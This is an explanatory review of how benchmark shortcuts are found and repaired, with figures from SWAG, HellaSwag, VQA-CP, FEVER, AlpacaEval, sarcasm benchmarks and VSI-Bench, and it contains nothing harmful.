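where ε is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. With ε = 0.01, an item whose label the probe predicts with 90% confidence gets a weight of 1.1, and one where the probe gives the correct label only 5% gets 16.8. A cue word then no longer favours any label overall, because the rarer items in which it points the wrong way count for more.

Training a model on SNLI with these weights lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test set from 87.0% to 78.9% and raised its accuracy on the hard items only from 73.8% to 75.4%. The clearest gain came from a model trained on MultiNLI and tested on JOCI, a dataset in which MultiNLI's cues are misleading. With a slightly larger ε, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6% on JOCI but fell by almost ten points on MultiNLI. Reweighting changes what a model learns from a benchmark's training set, so it can't help with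 a benchmark that has only a test set.

### Replacing the wrong options

In a multiple-choice test, the giveaway is often in the wrong options, so the maintainer can rewrite those and keep the question and the right answer. (A more drastic alternative is to drop the options and ask for a free answer.) Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) applied this idea when building *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question takes its context from one caption and its right ending from the next. In one example, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, then sets her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote the three wrong endings.

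The language model produced 1,023 candidate endings for each context, nine of which served as the provisional wrong options. Zellers and colleagues trained a group of classifiers on 80% of the contexts to tell real endings from generated ones. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its word choice and how predictable its words were. In the other 20% of contexts, the procedure removed two wrong endings that the classifiers had rated below the real one and added higher-rated candidates. The process was repeated with new random splits, and the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Finally, online workers read the real ending beside five generated ones, and Zellers and colleagues dropped generated endings that the workers rated as the best or as gibberish.

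People scored 88% on SWAG, and the best models of the time scored less than 60%. BERT, released soon afterwards, reached 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. When they gave BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%. Even without the context, BERT could therefore usually pick the right ending by telling the human-written ending from the machine-written ones.

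The filter hadn't prevented this because its classifiers were weaker than BERT and the language model that wrote the endings was poor. Even with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from the old language model stayed at about 75%, however many times the procedure swapped them. Accuracy dropped below 30% when the endings came from GPT, a stronger model from OpenAI.

HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It also replaced half of SWAG's video captions with passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Filtering brought BERT's score down to 35% when the WikiHow endings were one sentence long, 40% when they were two and 50% when they were three, since a longer machine-written ending has more chances to contain a detectable mistake. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences. On the finished set of 70,000 questions,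 BERT scored 47.3% in 2019 and people scored 95.6%. An older model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3%.

Human checking had a large effect on these figures, because much of the apparent difficulty came from bad questions. Before the checking, BERT scored 25.5% on the video questions, but people scored only 60%. A procedure that searches for wrong endings that look right will also find endings that are right. After several rounds in which workers threw out plausible endings that had been labelled wrong, people scored 94.0% and BERT 51.7%.

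### Pairing and mirroring items

Mirroring relies on the structure of the items, whereas deletion and replacement rely on a model to find what is wrong. For every item in which a cue goes with one answer, the maintainer adds one in which the same cue goes with the opposite answer. A model that uses only the cue then gets one of the two wrong.

*Making the V in VQA Matter*, by Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), added examples to VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, to counter a shortcut. People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, and they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was 87% accurate. Goyal and colleagues showed online workers a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but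 had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The new dataset, VQA v2, has nearly twice as many items as the original.

The accuracy of a model that received only the question fell from 48.2% on the original VQA dataset to 41.4% on VQA v2. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and by more on yes-or-no questions (81.2% to 70.4%). It reached 56.1% when retrained on an equally large sample of the new data, and 59.1% when retrained on all of it, so learning from the full set of paired items reversed most of the fall. Goyal and colleagues point out that the new task is also visually harder, because each new picture closely resembles the old one, so the missing shortcut explains only part of the fall.

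Pairs also allow a stricter score: the share of pairs in which a model gets both pictures right. One model with 57.1% accuracy on the original dataset got both right in 13.5% of the pairs, and in 17.7% after retraining.

The workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, often because the answer rarely varies, as with the colour of a banana. In about 9% of the pairs, the most common answer was the same for both pictures. These gaps in the pairing are partly why a question-only model still scored 43.0% after retraining on VQA v2.

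An exact mirror is possible when the items have the right logical form. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a benchmark whose items have this form. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible background assumptions, and the task is to choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

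BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below people without training in the task. But in 64% of the items, just one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and that assumption was the right one 61% of the time. BERT's best run still scored 71% when it was given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason.

In the benchmark, each wrong assumption, together with the reason, supports the opposite of the claim. This let Niven and Kao copy every item, negate the claim and swap the right and wrong assumptions. For example, the assumption that all search engines redirect to Google is wrong for the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly, but right for the claim that it is. In the combined set, each assumption is right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the claim scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items and tested on the mirrored set, scored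 53% in its best run. Its median over 20 runs was about 50%, down from 71% on the original test set.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The result does show that BERT hardly used the claim, which it needed to solve the task. But they also report that models trained on mirrored items scored above chance, and attribute this to cues that combine words in the claim with words in the assumption. Mirroring cancels any cue within a single assumption, but not necessarily one that depends on two parts of an item, like the paired code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI.

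Few benchmarks have items that can be mirrored so easily. For the others, someone has to write the missing counterparts, as Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) did by hand for FEVER in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a model decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. Workers had produced false claims by altering true ones, often with phrases such as "did not" or "refused to". BERT scored 61.7% on the claims alone, where guessing gives 33.3%. The cue is stronger when only the "supports" and "refutes" labels remain. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 79.1% on that version with the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence added.

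For each pair of claim and evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair with the same label but contrary facts. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the evidence supports it. In the second pair, he is American in both the claim and the evidence. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs creates two more, in which the evidence refutes the claim. Each claim and each piece of evidence now appears once with each label, so a model can't use either alone to predict the label.

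Researchers made a test set of 956 items from 239 original ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER to 58.3% on the new set, and that of the best system from a public FEVER competition fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Two people checked the labels of 285 items and agreed with 94% of them. The researchers judged it too expensive to write a whole training set this way. Changing the training method helped somewhat, and the best method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66.3%.

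Half of the evidence in the mirrored set is invented, so the set also tests whether a model follows the evidence over facts it has memorized, which FEVER rarely did. A model that has memorized that Tim Roth is English will tend to get the items with the American evidence wrong, even if it ignores giveaway phrases such as "did not". Schuster and colleagues intended this, since facts change and a fact-checker should go by its source. As a result, a lower score can come from relying too much on memorized facts as well as from relying on giveaway phrases.

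### Changing the split

A maintainer can also make a cue useless by dividing the existing items differently between the training and test sets, without writing or deleting any. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) grouped the VQA items that shared both the opening words of the question and the answer, so "What color is the" with the answer "white" formed one group and the same opening with "black" formed another. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, while making sure that nearly all the words needed for the test also occurred in training. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In the version made from the original VQA, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test.

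Scores fell much more than with paired pictures. On the new split made from VQA v2, the 2016 competition winner scored 36.3%, down from 59.7% on the ordinary split, and a question-only model scored 16.0%, down from 43.0%. One model led another by 52.0% to 51.6% on the ordinary split but trailed it by 25.0% to 27.5% on the new one.

On a balanced test the cue is uninformative, so a model that uses it scores about as well as one that guesses. In VQA-CP the cue points to the wrong answer, so using it is worse than guessing, and a model can score well by avoiding the answer that was usual in training. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a program that ignores the picture and all but the first words of the question. The program counts how often each answer followed those words in training, then picks an answer at random, with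 rarer answers proportionally more likely. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, more than any published method in the paper's comparison. On questions with other kinds of answers, it scored almost zero.

Published methods rarely reversed the answers so openly, but Teney and colleagues found that most of them benefited from the reversal in some way. VQA-CP has no separate validation set, so researchers had chosen their settings by test score, which favours any setting that happens to reverse the training answers. Researchers usually retrained the method on VQA v2 to check that it still did well on ordinary data, but this didn't reveal the problem because "yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, which leaves little to reverse.

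Teney and colleagues recommend holding back 8,000 of the VQA-CP training items and scoring the same trained model on those and on the test set. This exposes the program that reverses the answers, which gets 83.3% on yes-or-no questions in the test set but 55.4% on the held-back ones. They also recommend focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes-or-no nor numbers, because random guessing hardly ever succeeds on them.

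### Correcting the score

When the cue affects the grading, the items can stay as they are. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a language model judges a model's answers to instructions against those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's score by making it more verbose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) proposes a correction for length.

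They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises as a prediction from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

P(win) = σ(m + x + b·d), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here m is the model's quality relative to the baseline, x is the effect of the instruction, d is the difference in length, and b is how strongly the judge's decisions depend on d. Once the formula is fitted, the corrected score is the predicted chance of winning with d set to zero, averaged over all instructions. It estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. If m and x are zero and b·d is 1, the model wins σ(1), or 73%, of the actual comparisons, but its corrected score is σ(0), or 50%, because its whole advantage came from length.

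AlpacaEval's correction for length was checked against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the correlation between the two rankings of models from 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. It also made it much harder to gain points through length. The closer agreement suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had overvalued length compared with people. It doesn't show how much length should count, because voters on Chatbot Arena may like long answers too.

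Correcting the score needs no new answers from the models, so a maintainer can apply it to every earlier entry whose outputs are still on file. But it removes only the effect of the feature in the formula, and the judge may also favor other features, such as lists or a confident tone. The regression also can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they are more complete, the correction removes some deserved credit.

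### The repairs compared

| Repair | Do the items change? | Do labels need rechecking? | Can old outputs be rescored? | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting items (AFLite) | No, but fewer remain | Yes, because unclear items may become a larger share | Yes, on the items that remain | Easy but sound items disappear, and people score lower too |
| Reweighting training items (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No | No, models need retraining | Lower scores on the original test set |
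| Replacing wrong options (SWAG, HellaSwag) | Yes | Yes, because a new "wrong" option may be right | No | The style of the new options becomes a cue |
| Pairing or mirroring (VQA v2, FEVER Symmetric) | The old items stay and new ones join them | Yes, for the new items | Only on the old items | High cost, and some items have no natural counterpart |
| Changing the split (VQA-CP) | No | No | No, models need retraining | Methods can exploit the known reversal |
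| Correcting the score (length-controlled AlpacaEval) | No | No | Yes | Other cues remain, and useful length may lose credit |

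## What happened when laughter and speaker names were removed from a sarcasm benchmark?

MUStARD++ is a sarcasm benchmark of 1,202 clips, mostly from sitcoms. Each clip shows a character delivering one line, and comes with a transcript, the preceding dialogue and the speaker's name. Half of the lines are sarcastic. Wang and colleagues identified three cues, including laughter and speaker names, removed them to make MUStARD++R, and ran nine systems on both versions. F1 fell by 0.5 to 3 points for six systems and by 30 points for one, and rose for the other two.

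### The clips and the first test on new speakers

Castro, Hazarika and colleagues built the first version, MUStARD, in *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (2019). They found many of the sarcastic clips by searching the web for phrases such as "Chandler sarcasm" (Chandler is a character in *Friends*), and took 400 other clips from an existing *Friends* dataset. They also used software that detects audience laughter to cut eight seasons of *The Big Bang Theory* into clips, then adjusted the cuts to match the subtitles. Annotators found 345 sarcastic lines in 6,365 clips. The benchmark consists of those 345 and an equal number of sincere ones.

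Searching for a character's sarcasm turns up sarcastic clips of that character. To limit this, Castro and colleagues also included sincere lines by Chandler and by Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory*. But they kept Dorothy from *The Golden Girls*, who is sarcastic in all her clips, so that researchers could study speaker bias.

The researchers tested simple classifiers in two ways. In the speaker-dependent set-up, they split the clips at random, so the same characters appeared in training and testing. In the speaker-independent set-up, they trained on the other shows and tested on *Friends*. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the sarcastic and sincere labels, weighted by the number of clips with each label.

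| Input | Speaker-dependent | Speaker-independent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 64.6 | 59.8 |
| Sound | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| Picture | 67.4 | 53.6 |
| Words and picture | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| All three | 71.5 | 62.8 |
| Random guessing | 49.8 | 50.4 |

The picture was the most useful single input when the cast was familiar, but it was barely better than guessing when the cast was new. The picture features came from a network trained to recognise objects, and Castro and colleagues suspected that the classifier had used them to tell the characters apart. That is plausible, but testing on *Friends* also changes the sets, camera work and writing, so new faces don't explain the whole 14-point fall.

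A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding the speaker's name raised the classifier's score from 64.6 to 67.3 when its only other input was the words, but made almost no difference when it also had the picture. This would be expected if the classifier could already identify the speaker from the picture. Castro and colleagues also noticed that the classifier's correct answers for each character were divided between sarcastic and sincere in about the same proportions as the labels. This is weaker evidence, because a classifier that made mistakes at random would show the same pattern.

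Ray, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm*, extended the benchmark to MUStARD++ with later seasons of *The Big Bang Theory* and clips from *Silicon Valley*. They used "speaker-independent" more loosely, to mean that the model doesn't receive the speaker's name, though the same faces and voices can still appear in training and testing. They compared their speaker-independent score of 72.0 on the original MUStARD with the 63.1 that Castro and colleagues had reached with words and sound, but only the earlier model was tested on a cast that wasn't in its training data. Removing the name made little difference on MUStARD++, where the best scores were 70.2 without it and 70.3 with it.

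### The three cues

Wang and colleagues first examined the speaker as a cue to sarcasm. They used a chi-square test, which compares each character's numbers of sarcastic and sincere lines with the numbers expected if character and sarcasm were unrelated. The result was 166.7, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁷, so the link is almost certainly real. Dividing 166.7 by the number of clips and taking the square root measures the link's strength. For 1,202 clips this gives 0.37, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

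Counts from a later version of the dataset suggest that a few characters account for much of the link between speaker and sarcasm. *Sarcasm in Sight and Sound* (Bhosale, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2023) added about 160 clips from the hospital drama *House MD* to make that version, MUStARD++ Balanced. *Scale Is All You Need* (Gurjar and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gives counts for the six characters with the most clips in it. Chandler is sarcastic in 118 of his 156 lines, and the other five are sarcastic in between 48% and 57% of theirs. A program given only the speaker's name would therefore do well on Chandler but little better than guessing on the other five characters.

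The emotion labels were a far stronger cue. Annotators had labeled each line with the emotion the speaker displays (explicit) and the emotion the speaker means (implicit). Wang and colleagues found that the two differ in 99% of sarcastic lines and match in 94.7% of sincere ones. The phi coefficient for this link is 0.94, on the same scale as the 0.37 above. Classifying a line as sarcastic whenever its two emotion labels differ would be correct about 97% of the time.

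The link between implicit emotion and sarcasm in MUStARD++ is partly an annotation artefact. In an earlier set of emotion labels for MUStARD, 152 sarcastic lines had "happy" or "neutral" as the implicit emotion. Ray and colleagues thought this unlikely, reasoning that people use sarcasm when they feel something negative, and had the lines annotated again. Afterwards no sarcastic line had either label. The annotators had also asked for a new category, "ridicule", which they used for the implicit emotion of 226 sarcastic lines and no sincere ones. In MUStARD++, always choosing the more common sarcasm label for a line's implicit emotion would be right 87% of the time. The new emotion labels may well describe the speakers better than the old ones, but an annotator who has chosen "ridicule" has more or less decided that the line is sarcastic.

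The evidence on laughter is less precise. Wang and colleagues reviewed the clips and found that laughter often follows sarcastic lines and rarely follows sincere ones. This is a little surprising, because the clips from *The Big Bang Theory* were originally cut at the laughter, so many sincere lines from that show should also have had laughter nearby. Wang and colleagues also write that most studies ignore the laughter, but Ray and colleagues had mentioned it as a problem and tried to separate the voices from the background before analysing the sound.

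To make MUStARD++R, Wang and colleagues deleted the annotations that could serve as shortcuts, such as speaker names and emotions, and kept those about sarcasm. They then trimmed each clip to begin with the first spoken word and end with the last.

### How the scores changed

Six of the nine systems are fusion models, which combine words, sound and picture. Wang and colleagues developed one of them, MCIB. SpeechPrompt v2 classifies speech from the sound alone. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. The second column lists the cues marked as available on the original version.

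| System | Cues on the original version | F1, original | F1, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIB | Laughter | 76.85 | 75.64 |
| TBJE | Laughter, emotion | 71.82 | 68.75 |
| MUStARD++ baseline | Laughter, speaker | 71.38 | 70.03 |
| DIB | Laughter | 70.98 | 70.42 |
| ITHP | Laughter, speaker | 70.93 | 68.27 |
| SIB | Laughter | 69.39 | 68.21 |
| SpeechPrompt v2 | Laughter | 73.47 | 43.59 |
| GPT-4o | Speaker | 71.74 | 75.19 |
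| Gemini 2.5 | Speaker | 72.20 | 73.73 |

The percentages for the fusion models are consistent with a test set of 240 clips, a fifth of the benchmark. MCIB's recall of 75.83% on the cleaned version, for example, is 182 out of 240. At that size, a score of 75% has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 240), or about 5.5 points either way. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, which reduces random variation from training but not from the choice of test clips.

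Each clip is worth 0.4 points, so the fusion models' scores fell by the equivalent of one to seven clips. The margin of error for a fall is somewhat smaller than 5.5 points if both versions of the test set contain the same clips, but calculating it would require each model's answer to every clip. All six models scored lower, which is some evidence of a small real effect, but the individual falls are too small to show which model relied on the cues more. TBJE dropped from second to fourth among the fusion models, but fewer than two points separate those places on the cleaned version, so this isn't good evidence that the ranking changed.

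SpeechPrompt's accuracy fell from 78.33% on the original clips to 63.03% on the cleaned version, and its F1 fell from 73.47 to 43.59. These drops are much too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues' results table labels the 78.33% as precision, but with the reported recall of 58.06%, that would make F1 66.7. Their text calls it accuracy, which matches the reported F1 if the model found 72 of 124 sarcastic lines and raised no false alarms on the other 116 clips, getting 188 of 240 right. The scores on the cleaned version, including a recall of 27.87%, are what the model would get if it found 34 of 122 sarcastic lines in a set of 238, again with no false alarms.

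By this reconstruction, SpeechPrompt found fewer than half as many sarcastic lines after the cleaning. Its F1 fell by 30 points, and its accuracy fell by 15 points, nearly four times the typical gap due to chance. SpeechPrompt's reported F1 covers only the sarcastic label, whereas the fusion models' scores are described as weighted F1. SpeechPrompt's weighted F1 would be about 77 on the original version and 58 on the cleaned one, so it is fairer to compare a fall of about 20 points with theirs.

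Oddly, the model never flagged a sincere line as sarcastic. On the original clips, a laughter detector would produce this result if hardly any sincere lines were followed by laughter. But on the cleaned clips, all 34 lines that the model flagged were still sarcastic. It may have flagged only very obvious sarcasm, or another cue may have survived, such as laughter in the middle of a line, which trimming the ends doesn't remove. In the original MUStARD, 39% of the lines contain more than one sentence, so there is often room for a laugh between sentences.

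The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 don't show the effect of removing laughter, because the speaker is the only cue marked for them on the original version. Their figures are also consistent with F1 for the sarcastic label alone. GPT-4o's false alarms appear to have fallen from 59 to 49 and Gemini's from 59 to 42, while GPT-4o found about as many sarcastic lines as before and Gemini found six fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that character information misled the two models. A model that associates Chandler with sarcasm might well label too many of his lines sarcastic, though nobody tested this directly. If both models were tested on 240 clips, their accuracy rose from about 68% to about 72%, which could be chance. Their F1 on the original version is less impressive than it looks, because calling every clip sarcastic would have given about 66.

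### What the comparison leaves open

The cleaning removed several cues at once, so the results don't show how much each one contributed to the drops in score. The closest tests of a single cue are a few results on the original version, where the same system ran with and without an extra cue. Speaker information raised the F1 of the ABCA-IMI system from 70.90 to 75.20, but it raised the MUStARD++ baseline by only 0.4 points and lowered MCIB by 1.1. Emotion information raised the FIES system from 71.45 to 74.29. Comparing the two emotion labels would have given 97%, so FIES can't have been using the labels that way. ABCA-IMI, FIES and two other systems in the results table have no scores on the cleaned version.

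Deleting the name column also leaves the speaker visible and audible. On the cleaned version, MCIB scored 70.0 with the picture alone, one point less than with the words alone. It used the same kind of picture features as the 2019 classifier, which had fallen to 53.6 when tested on characters it hadn't been trained on. MCIB is a more elaborate model, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but MUStARD++R may still contain the speaker cue. Holding out characters, as Castro and colleagues did, would test for that cue better than hiding names does.

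Trimming has the opposite problem. Along with the laughter, it cuts the silence around a line and anything the speaker does just after it, such as rolling their eyes, which is a legitimate sign of sarcasm. The published comparison doesn't control for this, so it can't show how much of SpeechPrompt's drop came from losing the laughter. A control could cut the same amount of time from clips without laughter, or keep the full clip and silence only the laughter.

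Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how models interpret tone of voice in *When Models Hear What They Expect*. They tested two of Alibaba's Qwen Omni models, which accept both text and sound, on MUStARD++ and a set of Mandarin stand-up comedy, without training them on either dataset. To deal with audience laughter and other noise, they ran every recording through a speech-enhancement program designed to keep the voice and suppress everything else. In some conditions they also filtered out all sound above 300 hertz, which leaves the melody and rhythm of speech but makes the words largely unrecognisable.

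When the larger model received the voice as well as the transcript for the English clips, it mislabelled about ten more sincere lines as sarcastic per 100 clips and missed seven or eight fewer sarcastic ones. Total errors rose slightly, but F1 also rose, by 2.7 points, because it doesn't count correctly identified sincere lines. The smaller model's results hardly changed in English but shifted similarly in Mandarin.

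Chen and colleagues found that the sincere lines the model mistook for sarcasm tended to have a high pitch and irregular pauses. Actual sarcasm in MUStARD++ is louder, lower in pitch and somewhat longer than sincere speech. The loudness finding is less certain because leftover laughter could also make a clip louder. When the researchers changed only the pitch and pauses of sincere lines that the model had judged correctly, the model classified up to 60% of them as sarcastic. The same changes also caused errors in Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

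This tendency comes from the models rather than the benchmark, since high pitch doesn't predict sarcasm in these clips, so cleaning the dataset won't remove it. Chen and colleagues' result does show that a change in pausing can alter a model's answer without any change in laughter. They altered pauses within the lines and tested different models, so their result doesn't show that trimming had this effect on SpeechPrompt, but it is a good reason to want the control.

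### The same repair on a larger set of tweets

MMSD, a benchmark of about 24,600 tweets with pictures, allows a more precise comparison. In one example, the text expresses love for a city's traffic and the picture shows a jam. Tweets with hashtags such as #sarcasm were labelled sarcastic, and all others sincere. *MMSD2.0* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found two cues to the label in the text. Sarcastic tweets contained more than one hashtag on average and sincere tweets fewer than one, and 80.7% of the different emoji occurred with only one label. The emoji figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an emoji that occurs only once can't occur with both labels.

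They deleted all hashtags and emoji, then paid people to recheck every tweet labelled sincere, because people can be sarcastic without saying so. Over half of the samples were rechecked, though they write that over half were changed. The label counts imply that 78 of the 2,409 test tweets (3%) and about 5% of the training tweets changed from sincere to sarcastic.

| System | Input | F1, MMSD | F1, MMSD2.0 |
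|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Text | 92.45 | 76.21 |
| TextCNN | Text | 75.32 | 69.52 |
| ViT | Picture | 63.40 | 69.72 |
| ResNet | Picture | 61.53 | 57.58 |
| HKE | Both | 84.09 | 72.25 |
| Att-BERT | Both | 82.92 | 77.04 |
| Multi-view CLIP | Both | 85.55 | 84.10 |

On the original benchmark, RoBERTa used only the text and beat every system that also used the picture, although the task was supposed to require both. After the repair, its score fell 16 points, and several of those systems overtook it. HKE went from slightly ahead of Att-BERT to almost five points behind. The benchmark has ten times as many test items as MUStARD++, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of only about 1.6 points. That makes these changes much harder to attribute to chance than the changes among the sitcom models. Qin and colleagues think HKE fell behind because it had used hashtags and emoji to work out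 how the words in a tweet were related.

The picture-only models never received the hashtags or emoji, so deleting those can't have affected their scores, yet ViT gained six points of F1 and ResNet lost four. The new labels may explain part of this, and so may differences in how the models were run, because Qin and colleagues took most of the original scores from an earlier paper. But they ran RoBERTa themselves on both versions, and its accuracy fell from 93.97% to 79.66%. The new training labels may have had some effect, but the 3% of test labels that changed could directly account for only about three of those 14 points, so most of the fall probably comes from the deleted text.

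The repair removed the hashtag count, which is a shortcut, but it also removed the meaning of the hashtags, which can be a fair clue to sarcasm. Any reader could tell from one deleted hashtag, #terrible_food, that praise for a meal wasn't meant seriously. Part of RoBERTa's lower score may therefore reflect tweets that had become harder for people too. The multi-view CLIP model, which Qin and colleagues designed, lost only 1.5 points and finished first by a wide margin, so the picture and the remaining text still contained enough information for a high score.

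## How much of a vision benchmark can be answered without the image, and what does removing those questions change?

A vision benchmark pairs each question with an image or video, and a model's blind score is its score without that image or video. Blind scores vary widely. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 83% of one set of medical image questions without the images. Text-only models did no better than guessing on MMStar, a benchmark filtered to exclude questions that can be answered without the image. Removing the questions that models can answer blind usually lowers scores, but often has little effect on how much the image adds to a model's score.

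### Knowledge of the world and patterns in the test

A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without watching the video if it knows how tall refrigerators usually are. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this a knowledge-based shortcut. A statistical shortcut relies on patterns in the test's questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench has questions about which of two objects in a picture is closer, and books are the correct answer to 60 of the 64 that include them.

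These shortcuts need different repairs. A designer can vary the counts so that "2" is no longer a good guess, but a model could still guess the size of the refrigerator without the image. Asking about things whose size varies more, such as radiators, would help with size questions.

MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams, charts and other images, seems to have mainly the knowledge-based kind. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of one vision model and found that blind scores on MMMU rose with the size of its language model, while those on VSI-Bench stayed flat. How much the images help also depends on the subject. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that a system built on the language model GLM-5.2 scored 36.7% on MMMU's accounting questions without the images and 56.7% with them. In art, it scored 63.3% without them and 56.7% with them. These percentages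 are consistent with 30 questions per subject, so the difference in art would be only two questions, but the images weren't much help there.

### Training a probe on the test itself

An ordinary blind test shows what a model can already answer without the image. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test measures what a model could learn from patterns in the test itself.

1. Hide the images or videos and keep the text of the questions and answer options.
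2. Split the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
3. Train a text-only language model (Qwen2-7B) on four folds, including the right answers, and score it on the fifth.
4. Start again with an untrained copy and a different fifth fold, until every question has a score from a copy that never trained on it.
5. Average the scores and subtract the untrained model's score on the same questions.

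On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. If that probability averages 25% before training and 40% after, the gain is 15 points. Numerical answers earn partial credit for being close. The procedure took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on one GPU.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind accuracy |
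|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | not tested |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which have the largest gains, both consist of template-written questions. Several questions can be about the same scene, which might inflate the gain, but keeping each scene's questions in one fold only lowered the VSI-Bench gain to 17.0 points. The CV-Bench gain is less stable, ranging from about 13 to 18 points across reruns and splits.

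On MMMU, the probe learned almost nothing, although GPT-4o answered more than half of the questions correctly without the images. This suggests that GPT-4o relied on what it had learned before the test. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the probe's gain was −0.7 when Brown and colleagues averaged probabilities but 5.4 points when they counted correct answers. The probe also had only 847 MMMU questions to learn from, about a sixth as many as in VSI-Bench.

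Subtracting the untrained score doesn't perfectly separate knowledge from test statistics. Brown and colleagues built a second, simpler probe that learned the typical size of each kind of object from the other folds. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench, for example, average 90 centimetres in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The probe scored 61.4% on the object-size questions, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that used only the frequency of the answers. But the usual size of a dishwasher is also a fact about the world, so some of the 17.9-point gain may come from ordinary knowledge that Qwen2-7B lacked, or didn't express precisely, before training.

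Developers can teach a model these patterns without having the test answers. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who looked only at the first figure could mistake learning the answer patterns for better spatial reasoning.

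### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues also propose Iterative Bias Pruning to remove the exploitable questions. It deletes the questions that are easiest for the blind probe, retrains the probe on the rest, and repeats until it has deleted a set number or no remaining question scores above a threshold. This is close to AFLite, except that the probe never receives the image.

The released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, came from hand-written filters instead. The filters used answer statistics for each type of question, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The specially trained LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average.

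At the same removal rate, the automatic method produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7. A milder run that removed 19.5% of the questions didn't widen the gap.

| Model | Sighted, original | Sighted, debiased | Gap, original | Gap, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 | 58.3 | 19.2 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, specially trained | 57.1 | 48.7 | 12.4 | 16.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 | 38.4 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
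| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.0 | 37.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 | 41.5 | 11.1 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 37.0 | 31.9 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 | 29.6 | 9.0 | 8.5 |

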